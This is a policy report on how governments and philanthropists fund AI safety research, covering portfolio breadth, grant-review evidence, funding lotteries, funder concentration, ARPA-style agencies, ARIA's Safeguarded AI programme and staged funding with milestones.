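Cloud computing credits, such as those Amazon Web Services gives the Alignment Project, are quicker to arrange than a public machine but easier to withdraw. With either, small groups will probably need engineers to help them run large experiments, and sharing a few would cost less than hiring one for every group.

The funder should decide on grants and computing time together. If a separate committee awards the computing time, a group can win a grant and then find that it has no chips to use, and a team of five costs about £50,000 for every month it waits.

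## How widely should money be spread across research approaches?

A funder could award sixty grants and still be betting on one idea, if every project is a version of it. Its list of winners might look as varied as that of a funder backing sixty different ideas.

### Counting ideas instead of grants

Suppose a government funds 20 projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI systems. If the projects are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent. Suppose instead that the projects fall into four independent groups of five, and the projects in each group all succeed or all fail together. Each group then has the same 5 per cent chance of success as a single project, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent.

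Both portfolios produce one success on average, but the second usually produces none and occasionally produces five. Breadth matters here because the first working method is worth far more than four more versions of it. Breadth would matter less for work whose benefits add up, such as finding and repairing separate security flaws.

In practice, two teams with the same idea can get different results because one is more skilful or luckier. Suppose each idea has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and each team has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound idea work. Every project still has a 5 per cent chance of success, but the portfolio now falls between the two extremes.

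| How the 20 projects are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 20 separate ideas | 64% |
| Four ideas with five teams each, and teams can fail separately | 33% |
| Four ideas with five teams each, and teams succeed or fail together | 19% |
| One idea with 20 teams, which succeed or fail together | 5% |

With these numbers, five teams working on one idea are about as likely to succeed as two teams working on different ideas. A second team on the same idea is useful, but a fifth adds very little.

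A funder can count the distinct ideas it is funding by asking what would have to be true for each project to work. For example, several ways of monitoring an AI model depend on the model writing out its reasoning in words that people can follow, so they would all fail if models learned to reason in some other form. A project's academic discipline is a poor guide to its assumptions. CIFAR describes its four projects in the Alignment Project as drawing on fields like game theory, statistics and physics, but a physicist and a statistician can easily rely on the same assumption about how models behave.

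### Can reviewers pick the winners?

A funder would have less need to spread its money widely if experts could predict which projects would succeed. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this on more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Panels of scientists had scored each application from 0, the best, to 100. Among projects from the same field and year whose leaders had similar records, those with scores about ten points worse received 15 per cent fewer citations and produced 7 per cent fewer papers on average. The scores were especially good at predicting which grants would lead to very highly cited papers.

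Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that range, the scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

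Both results can be true. The figures from Fang and colleagues imply that grants scoring ten points better received about 96 more citations on average, a large difference given the median of about 128, although some of it may come from changes in citation habits over the years. Scores still explain little of the variation in citations because grants differ so much for other reasons. Reviewers can therefore improve a funder's odds without being able to pick the one project that deserves the whole budget.

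Neither study can show how the rejected applications would have turned out. Both also measure success largely by citations, which come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. If a whole field wrongly dismisses an idea, reviewers will mark it down and other researchers will probably not cite it. AI safety reviewers have a much shorter record of successes and failures to learn from than medical researchers, so their scores are probably less reliable than the NIH's.

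Most agencies take a simple average of reviewers' scores, which can make this worse. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. A proposal that scores 9 and 3 loses to one that scores 7 and 7, even if the reviewer who gave the 9 has seen something important.

Some philanthropic funds instead let individuals choose grants on their own. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to spend on quick grants. Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, runs a similar scheme, which four people used in 2023 to give $143,000 to a new research group called Timaeus. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant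 from Coefficient Giving. Manifund picked this example to raise money for the scheme, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers cannot rank the good proposals reliably, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the proposals that fall below a quality threshold, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could do this with the top 20 per cent of its proposals.

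New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a funding lottery in 2013. Because chance decided who won, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues) could compare winners and losers as in a medical trial. The study followed only 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, so it could have detected only a large effect.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, uses a lottery for grants of up to £10,000. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants* (2025) says the Academy wanted a simpler, more transparent process and less work for its assessors. After four rounds, its chief executive said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that unsuccessful applicants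 accepted the result more readily. The Academy had no comparison group, so something other than the lottery may have attracted some of the new applicants.

Britain's Natural Environment Research Council was more cautious about its own scheme, in which reviewers put proposals into bands before the draw. NERC (2025) found slightly less bias against minority applicants than in its earlier schemes, but the difference was small and depended heavily on the outcome of the draw. A lottery also cannot correct any bias in the banding. However, it is cheap to run and saves panel members the time they would spend ranking similar proposals.

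These trials provide evidence about fairness and workload, but not about whether lotteries lead to better research. The case for a lottery in AI safety is therefore mostly that it costs little and gives unfashionable ideas a chance. For example, AISI could have funded the 30 proposals its reviewers felt surest about on the Alignment Project's shortlist of 101, then drawn the other 30 winners at random from the remaining 71.

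However, a simple draw would not make the portfolio much broader. If 70 per cent of the eligible proposals rely on one idea, about 70 per cent of the winners will too. A funder that wants breadth needs to hold a separate draw for each approach or limit how many winners can share an assumption.

### Where the money comes from

In January 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation's adviser, then called Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

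Coefficient Giving has since grown very quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). But other funders have grown too, according to Manifund's estimates from November 2026, which use a slightly broader definition of Coefficient's AI safety giving.

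| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not estimated | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
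| **Coefficient's share of the total** | **72%** | **54%** |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 per cent. Coefficient's share has probably fallen since 2025, but Todd's figure of "more than half" still holds.

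The funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A group that Coefficient turns down can now get a second opinion from the Fund, though some of the money would still be his.

Much of the future funding may also come from a common source. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a projection that people and foundations with shares in OpenAI and Anthropic will provide roughly $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, for all causes. If those shares fell sharply, many of the new donors would have less to give at the same time. TNW adds that this could happen just when outside scrutiny of the companies mattered most.

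### What happens when the main funder says no

Todd listed several kinds of group that Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, researchers who study whether AI systems could be sentient, and programmes for school pupils. Good Ventures was also turning down most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave. Todd guessed that such groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In a grant round he helped judge, he estimated that the bar for them was 1.5 to 3 times higher than for other groups, so a project might need to offer two or three times as much good per dollar to win the same grant.

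These are one well-placed person's guesses, but the main funder has made a similar point. Coefficient Giving says that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. Partly for that reason, it can usually point outside donors to grants it considers two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures makes. Coefficient wrote this to attract donors, so the multiple may be too high.

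Dependence affects successful applicants too. Lewars, in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), recalls strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He argues that many of its grantees could not find another funder to replace it as their main supporter. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is probably an example. Coefficient staff recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years. One year of that funding is more than half the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for 114 organisations.

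Lewars advises donors and manages a fund, so he would benefit if they spread their money more widely, as he acknowledges. He also gives a serious argument against his own view. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can go ahead if only the most optimistic of them approves it. Suppose ten funders each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving research that would help attackers more than defenders. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them approves it is 65 per cent. Adding independent funders raises the chance of such a mistake, just as adding independent research ideas raises the chance that one succeeds. Lewars proposes a handful of large funders who consult each other, which seems sensible for research that could do harm. There is little reason to give other funders a say when the risk is only that a theorem turns out to be useless.

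### Which approaches get the money

Measuring how funding divides between research approaches is much harder, because a general grant to an organisation may support several. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) attempts this using a database of grants from 2005 to mid-2026. Of the roughly $764 million in grants it could itemise, about 43 per cent went to building up the field through fellowships, new funds and government programmes. Only about $1 million went to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although researchers were publishing hundreds of papers a year on it by 2025.

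The interpretability figure almost certainly understates total spending. AI companies pay for much of this research themselves, and the database leaves out donors' overall totals and pledges. These omissions also weaken the database's finding that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Coefficient alone now expects to commit more in one year than the database records for the whole field in two decades.

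Agent foundations is a clearer example of an approach that lost support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered it, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Some researchers still want to do related work. According to Manifund, a small fund for research on corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down, received more than 100 applications in its first round. It made eight awards, worth $132,000 in total.

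Aagaard reports in *Time to break concentration* that a fifth of Denmark's researchers received almost 90 per cent of the grant money from 15 foundations. He suggests that funders with similar ideas of excellence can each make sound decisions and still produce a more concentrated system than any of them wanted. He recommends that funders look at the whole portfolio, including one another's grants, before choosing.

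### The case against breadth

Spreading money widely is a mistake if the funder knows that a few approaches are much better than the rest. In the example of 20 independent projects, putting the whole budget into one approach would make sense if that approach then had a better than 64 per cent chance of success. Few people would claim that for any current approach to alignment. But a funder might reasonably believe that three or four approaches have most of the promise, and give them most of its money.

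Coefficient has chosen to make some very large bets, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones. Its grant to Resolution is worth more than four times the whole Alignment Project. A large organisation can pursue several ideas at once and drop the bad ones quickly, so one big grant may be less concentrated than it looks. But the same leaders choose all those ideas, and they may share a blind spot.

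The supply of good supervisors also limits how widely money can be spread. New researchers learn which experiments are worth running from people who have run many, so an approach with only two experienced people cannot absorb 20 beginners. Todd expected diminishing returns from adding places to MATS, a fellowship programme with a strong record of training safety researchers. If a government spreads its money over 20 approaches, some of the groups it funds will probably have nobody who can tell a promising result from a mistake.

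Spreading money widely also takes more of grantmakers' time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a member of Coefficient's staff, says that most of the new philanthropic money is held up because very few people can assess proposals. It says a new employee can expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. At the Alignment Project's average award, that would mean assessing about 50 successful proposals, plus all the unsuccessful ones. When another funder, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in small grants, it received 581 applications and funded 33. Weak projects take up more time later, when other researchers have to read the papers and find the errors.

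These objections are good reasons to fund eight approaches instead of 40, but not to fund only one or two. The shortage of people should also ease as the field trains more of them.

### What should governments add?

A government can fund work that philanthropists leave out, or add money to groups they have already assessed. Adding money to those groups is quicker and needs fewer expert staff. But Coefficient has more money than its staff can spend, so it could often have funded a good project itself. The Alignment Project's £27 million is less than 4 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit this year, so AISI would hardly change the field by spending the same sum on Coefficient's favourite groups.

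The same amount could transform a neglected approach. For example, it is more than 250 times the first round of the corrigibility fund, although corrigibility research is too small an area to absorb it all. But other funders may have left an idea alone because it is bad, so officials should find out why a group has no philanthropic money. If experts studied the proposal and found a flaw, that is strong evidence against it. The lack of money is almost no evidence about the quality of the research if the funder was short of staff or worried about its reputation, or if the group did not want to appear dependent on an American donor.

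Governments cannot fill every funding gap. A ministry that funded think tanks close to one political party would rightly attract criticism, and it could not fund political campaigns at all. Theoretical research and safety groups outside the United States are better candidates. For most public grant budgets, it would be reasonable to spend the larger part on credible approaches with little other support and the rest on well-regarded groups that need something specific, such as computing time. This split is a judgement, since nobody has tested different splits against each other.

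Governments could also protect the field against a fall in AI share prices. A crash would reduce tax revenue too, but by much less than the fortunes of donors whose wealth is mostly in two companies. A ministry could hold some money in reserve to keep experienced teams together if several donors cut their grants in the same year.

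## What have ARPA-style agencies achieved?

A ministry that wants to support a neglected approach needs someone to find it. Most public funders don't employ anyone to do this. They invite proposals and ask a panel to choose among them. An ARPA-style agency hires a scientist or engineer for a few years to pick a neglected problem, design a programme around it and choose the projects.

The US government created the first of these agencies, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, to avoid further technological surprises. It is now called DARPA, with a D for defence. By 2018 it was spending about $3 billion a year on outside research through roughly 100 programme directors, whom it calls programme managers.

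### How the model works

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes four features that DARPA shares with ARPA-E, the American energy agency that copied its model in 2009.

DARPA is free of many normal government rules. Its head reports to the top of the department, it has few layers of management, and it can hire people quickly at salaries the civil service would not allow. Special contracting powers let it commit millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight. Directors come from universities, companies or other parts of government, stay for three to five years and then leave.

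Each director designs a programme around a goal. At ARPA-E this can take 18 months of a three-year term, and directors spend most of those months talking to researchers and companies. The director then pitches the idea to the agency's leaders, who might approve $30 million for ten teams. The goal is often numerical. In 2010, applicants to an ARPA-E programme on batteries for the electricity grid had to show how their design could reach a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the industry later adopted that figure as a benchmark.

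The director also chooses the projects. ARPA-E collects scores from outside reviewers but does not have to follow them. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if it had picked those with the highest average scores. Its directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, which averaging penalises. They often back competing technologies within one programme and introduce researchers to one another to form stronger teams.

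Finally, the director manages projects while they run, and can change their budgets and milestones or end them. Researchers have less freedom to explore as a result, and Azoulay and colleagues accept that this freedom has produced excellent science elsewhere. The director does much of the exploring instead, so a mediocre director does more damage than a mediocre official in an ordinary grant office.

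Azoulay and colleagues suspect that these features work best together, though nobody had tested this when they wrote. They are probably right, because a director who can choose risky projects but cannot stop them will pay for a lot of failures. A ministry that copied only the quarterly progress reports would add paperwork without gaining a director's judgement about which projects to start or stop.

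#### When it fits

They recommend the model only under certain conditions, including that the work has a mission with measurable goals. They doubt the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to understand the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand.

ARPA-style agencies are most useful when a technology exists but is immature. Performance usually improves slowly while few people are working on a technology, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. In the early slow period, a well-chosen project may show that an obscure idea deserves much more effort.

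There should also be a barrier that stops good ideas from reaching users. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and have to compete with cheap, established products from the day they go on sale. A start-up with a promising drug has an easier route to market, because large pharmaceutical companies routinely buy such firms.

### DARPA's famous successes

DARPA's reputation rests on inventions such as the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft. Some of the claims about its part in these inventions come from a report it commissioned for its fiftieth anniversary, but historians also credit it with a role in the internet, the personal computer and the laser.

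Counting DARPA's failures is much harder because a researcher would need its internal records, and Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics who had ever seen them. Those two, Roland and Shiman, wrote about a single programme, DARPA's attempt to build machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993.

Even with complete records, an evaluator might not be able to tell whether the agency chooses projects well, because the successes that justify it are so rare. If one project in 1,000 transforms an industry, an agency that funds 100 projects has a 90 per cent chance of having no such success. An agency twice as good at choosing still has an 82 per cent chance of having none, so an evaluator who compared the two would probably see no difference.

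It is also unclear which period of DARPA's history governments should copy. In the 1960s and 1990s it mostly funded good people and gave them freedom. In the mid-1970s and again from 2001 to 2008, it set strict milestones and ended projects that missed them. The share of its money going to university researchers also halved between 2001 and 2008. ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, began under the looser approach of the 1960s. Its director, Robert Taylor, gave the contract to a team he had helped to assemble instead of the large defence company Raytheon, partly because he thought the team was a better cultural fit.

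DARPA also has an advantage over most of its imitators because the armed forces may buy what it develops. The economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that having this single customer was essential to DARPA's success. Azoulay and colleagues disagree and think its clear mission matters more. They point out that DARPA still influences computers and microchips, although the military now buys only a small share of the world's supply. Their argument works for computers, which have plenty of other buyers, but is weaker for technology that nobody else wants to pay for, which may include some AI safety research.

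### What happened to ARPA-E's first start-ups

ARPA-E is easier to evaluate, partly because it once published a list of promising applicants it had turned down. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues) follows 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010. It compares them with rejected applicants from that list, start-ups funded by the Department of Energy's ordinary renewable-energy office, and other American clean-technology firms. The study covers 1,287 companies in all, none more than five years old in 2010.

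The table compares the first three groups with the other clean-technology firms, adjusting for age, type of technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. It uses a sample of 238 companies chosen to resemble the ARPA-E firms closely.

| Group | Patents filed, 2011–14 | Venture capital, 2011–17 | Sale or stock-market listing | Survival to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by ARPA-E | About twice as many | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
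| Rejected by ARPA-E | No clear difference | About a tenth as much | Probably less likely | Less likely |
| Funded by the ordinary office | No clear difference | About 1.8 times as much | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The patent result is fairly solid for such a small group, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times as many patents. The cause is less certain. ARPA-E gave its companies expert attention as well as money, and that attention may explain the difference, since the ordinary office's grants did not lead to more patents. But ARPA-E also liked to advertise its patents, so directors may have encouraged companies to file them. Or the directors may have picked more inventive companies. Goldstein and colleagues note that picking such companies would itself be a useful skill, and the officials in Howell's study seemed to lack it.

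The business results are much less certain. In the matched sample, the best estimate is that ARPA-E's companies raised nearly twice as much venture capital as similar firms. But the sample included only 25 ARPA-E companies, so the true figure could be anything from 30 per cent less to five times as much. The study therefore found no proof of a commercial benefit, but it could easily have missed a large one.

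ARPA-E's companies also did far better than the applicants it rejected. If its applicants were generally working on riskier or more expensive technology than ordinary clean-technology firms, the award may have helped the winners to catch up with those firms. However, the winners were already stronger, as 56 per cent of them had raised venture capital before 2010, compared with 18 per cent of the rejected firms. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this but could not do so for the quality of the companies' ideas. They could not repeat Howell's comparison of narrow winners with narrow losers because ARPA-E had not ranked its rejected applicants.

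They think a gap remained after the grant, because a company can use public money to invent a better battery and then find that nobody will pay for the factory. They suggest that governments also fund large demonstrations and buy some of the products. AI safety groups could face a similar gap. A programme might double the number of papers on monitoring AI agents without any developer changing how it monitors its own agents.

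### The newer agencies

Governments have since copied the model. Germany set up SPRIND in 2019, the United States set up the health agency ARPA-H in 2022, and Britain set up ARIA in 2023. Health is not an obvious fit under Azoulay and colleagues' conditions, because drug companies readily buy start-ups, but ARPA-H's remit goes well beyond drugs.

All three are too young for a study like the one of ARPA-E's start-ups, which followed companies for nine years after their awards. A similar study of ARIA's first AI safety grants would not be possible until about 2033. In the meantime, evaluators can check whether an agency follows the ARPA model, in which directors pick a goal, choose the projects and change course when they turn out to be wrong. ARIA has described one programme in enough detail for this.

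### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the most direct test of the ARPA model in AI safety. It has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project, and has been running since mid-2024.

Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer. Developers usually look for dangerous behaviour by testing a model on many questions or asking skilled people to provoke it. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that a test can reveal a fault but gives little assurance that there are no others. The programme would try to prove mathematically that an AI system stays within agreed limits, using a set of safeguards called a "gatekeeper". For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

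1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm.
2. They set a limit. In Dalrymple's example, the chance that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. An AI model searches for a proof that the system stays below this limit under every starting condition that the engineers consider plausible.
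4. A small, simple program checks the proof. People can verify this checker themselves, so they do not have to trust the AI that found the proof.
5. If the proof is correct, the operator can switch the system on, while watching for signs that the real grid is behaving differently from the model.

The last step matters because the proof is only about the model. If the engineers forgot to include in the model that a storm can bring down two power lines at once, even a correct proof would not protect anyone from that failure.

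#### The original plan

Dalrymple divided the programme into three strands, each meant to answer a common objection. The first would build the mathematical language and software, to show that people can define safety precisely enough to prove it. The second would train AI systems to use these tools, to show that a provably safe system can also perform well. The third would apply the results in areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, to show that someone would use them.

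The programme was meant to end with a demonstration in at least one field where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple's larger hope was to convince governments and AI companies that powerful AI could be useful within proven limits. They might then agree to use it only that way until the world was better protected. He thought such an agreement was plausible if it lasted under 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

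ARIA spread its early funding widely. Its *Safeguarded AI* lists theory grants for 22 projects, run by universities from Edinburgh to Pisa and Tallinn and by a few companies, non-profits and independent researchers. It marks 15 as active and seven as closed, but does not show whether those seven finished on schedule or ended early. Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Separate teams of social scientists and lawyers studied who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

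The awards varied a lot in size. ARIA (2025) lists £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre for three months' work and £994,424 to the company Zeroth Research over 15 months. ARIA (2026) lists £186,017 over six months to Timaeus, the research group that Manifund's donors had backed early on.

Funding for the machine-learning strand was much more concentrated. ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30 per cent of the whole budget, to a single non-profit. Dalrymple wanted this organisation to work in secret because its methods could also help people misuse AI. He also wanted it to have a diverse board that would decide what to publish. ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

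#### How the plan changed

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than expected, and that commercial models would probably soon do much of what the non-profit was supposed to develop. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, and its chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. The chief executive agreed during a call.

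ARIA then dropped the planned second round of the applications strand, for power grids, supply chains and similar systems, but let the existing projects finish. It also replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser, with Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

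| | Plan in 2024 | Plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can work inside proven limits, and build agreement to use it only that way | Use AI to build software and infrastructure that is provably reliable |
| Tools | One of three strands | Expanded with the £18 million |
| Machine learning | One large non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and others | Cybersecurity first, others later |

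A DARPA programme called HACMS is a promising precedent in cybersecurity. It used mathematical proofs to secure the software of real vehicles, including a piloted helicopter, and the software withstood attacks by expert testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. But such proofs took a great deal of work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, says that proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of this work.

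The call offered £20 million. ARIA expected to pay three to six teams £2.5–3.5 million each to build secure software, and one independent team £2–3 million to attack it. The attackers are needed because software that has been proved secure can still be insecure if the proof's assumptions are wrong. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building software and proving claims about its security, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and in the last week the team reviews the results and agrees a new target with ARIA.

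ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, slightly more than planned. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android phones and ways of containing AI agents. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so they can have finished at most one full cycle by early December. ARIA is still accepting applications. One batch closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams from that batch will have less than a year for their projects, which must end by November 2027, a month before the whole programme ends.

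Results from the older projects are modest so far. ARIA highlights a team led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified where provably safe AI would help most. It is now working with companies to test its ideas. The work is useful preparation, but the team is still some way from an AI system that runs part of a supply chain with a proven safety limit.

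#### Was ARIA right to change course?

Cancelling the £18 million award was probably a good decision. If, as Dalrymple expected, AI companies were about to do much of the same work, the award would have added little. An ordinary grant council might have recognised this and still made the award because it had already announced the competition. The cancellation was bad for the applicants, who had spent months on their proposals.

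It is harder to say whether the new plan is better than the old one. The original question was how to keep a powerful AI system within safe limits. Most of the new work protects ordinary software from attackers who use AI, which is valuable but closer to cybersecurity than to alignment. ARIA has not abandoned the original question, because the tools could still help people check what AI systems build. But if the programme succeeds, governments may learn more from it about funding secure software than about funding AI safety.

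The episode also shows how much a programme depends on its director's forecasts. Dalrymple's plan assumed that the most dangerous AI models might not become openly available, and ARIA now says events have disproved this. A committee could have made the same mistake, but would probably have taken longer to correct it.

### Does AI safety meet the conditions?

AI safety as a whole has a mission but few measurable goals. Nobody can put a number on how aligned a model is, as a battery engineer can on cost per kilowatt-hour. Some narrower problems can be given numerical targets. For example, a director could ask for a tenfold cut in the cost of proving a line of code correct, or for a monitor that catches 99 per cent of an AI agent's attempts at sabotage in an agreed test while wrongly blocking fewer than one action in 1,000. The second target is riskier, because a monitor may do well in the test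 and badly elsewhere.

Most AI safety technology is certainly immature, and some may be too immature for an ARPA-style agency, which needs something to improve. Agent foundations has no such technology yet, so ordinary grants are likely to suit it better. Safeguarded AI partly addressed this problem when it funded very abstract mathematics, by asking all the theorists to contribute to one document defining the languages that the programme's software teams would then use.

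Good safety ideas also face obstacles to adoption, because companies gain only part of the benefit. But AI companies move much faster than electricity companies. Partway through a three-year programme, it may become clear that AI companies are about to solve its problem for their own reasons, as happened with Safeguarded AI after about a year and a half. A director in this field should therefore check every few months whether the problem each project addresses is still neglected.

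The ARPA model seems to fit part of AI safety quite well, mainly security, monitoring and formal proof, but it would be a poor way to fund the whole field. It also needs directors who know the subject and are willing to leave better-paid jobs for a few years. Such directors are hard to find because few people can judge safety research.

#### Who would use the results?

ARIA says the ultimate test of its cybersecurity work is whether people adopt it. Under the 2024 plan, adoption depended on rival companies and governments accepting limits on their most valuable systems, and each had a reason to let the others go first. The new plan has more natural customers. A water company whose pumps communicate over the internet would benefit from a firewall that attackers cannot break, even if its competitors did not install one. Dalrymple suggested such a firewall as an early demonstration.

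AI companies may also use the tools, because they need difficult tasks to train their models on and a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases. That would spread the tools quickly, but it would also make the models more capable, and a model that is better at writing proofs isn't necessarily safer in other ways.

Someone will also have to maintain the software after the programme ends in December 2027. ARIA is making the tools free for anyone to use, so no company will earn much by maintaining them, and Ammann lists their upkeep as an open question. The British government could partly solve this by becoming a customer, as the armed forces are for DARPA. It has many networks to protect, and if it promised to install the first firewall that survives ARIA's attackers, the teams would have a buyer, which most of ARPA-E's start-ups never had.

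## How should milestones and stopping rules work?

ARIA cancelled its £18 million award before paying anyone. Funders more often discover that a project is weak after it has hired staff and spent half its grant. Staged funding limits this loss because the funder starts with small awards, reviews what the teams have found, and gives larger awards to the projects that pass.

### Paying for information first

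A small first award works like a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later but no obligation to. A funder that spends £250,000 on a year's trial can add £1 million if the trial goes well, or keep the £1 million if it goes badly. The trial is worth paying for only if its result could change whether the funder adds the £1 million.

Suppose a government has £20 million for AI safety research. One approach in ten is promising, nobody can tell which in advance, and a promising approach succeeds only with a grant of at least £1 million. If the government makes 20 grants of £1 million straight away, it backs two promising approaches on average.

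It could instead spend half the money on 40 trial grants of £250,000. Four of the 40 approaches would be promising. If reviewers then pass 80 per cent of the promising approaches and 20 per cent of the rest, about three promising approaches and seven others will pass. The remaining £10 million pays for ten full grants, so the government backs about three promising approaches instead of two. But if the reviewers choose at random, the government will back only one promising approach, half as many as it would have backed without the trials.

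| How the government spends £20 million | Promising approaches that get £1 million |
|---|---|
| 20 full grants and no trials | 2.0 |
| Trials, and reviewers pass 80% of promising approaches and 20% of others | 3.1 |
| Trials, and reviewers pass 70% and 30% | 2.1 |
| Trials, and reviewers pass 60% and 40% | 1.4 |
| Trials, and reviewers choose at random | 1.0 |

Staging helps only if the review is fairly good. Here, reviewers must pass promising approaches a little over twice as often as the others just to match the plan without trials. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety reviewers can do this. A year's work should be easier to judge than a proposal, but a year may be too short to tell a good idea from a bad one. Staging also requires the best teams to apply for the full grant, and many of the strongest firms in the Department of Energy's SBIR programme did not.

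Trials also have to be cheap. At £500,000 each, the government could afford only 20. About two of those would be promising, so even with the better reviewers it would back no more promising approaches than if it had skipped the trials. A theorist or a small team with free computing can do a useful year's work for £250,000. A team that experiments on models near the frontier cannot, so a funder should either ask it to try its idea on a small model first or give it the full grant at once.

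### How ARPA-E changed its projects

ARPA-E reviews its projects every quarter. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of a National Academies assessment that Congress requested, covers the agency's first six years, when the average award was $2.3 million. Each team agreed technical milestones with its programme director before starting work. At each review, the director rated the project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a major one and might not recover.

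The Department of Energy still calls these milestones "strict" in its budget request for 2027, but directors changed them often. At least 45 per cent of projects gained or lost a milestone. The share with any change is probably higher, because the agency's database missed many changes to targets and deadlines. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might lower the target, move the deadline or drop the milestone. The director might also make the next milestone harder if a team met one easily.

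Budgets and timetables changed too, and mostly grew, with the average project gaining $0.2 million and half a year. ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, and 22 of them had a red rating in their final quarter. The chapter gives two totals for completed projects, 440 and 234, so the share that ended early was either 6 or 11 per cent.

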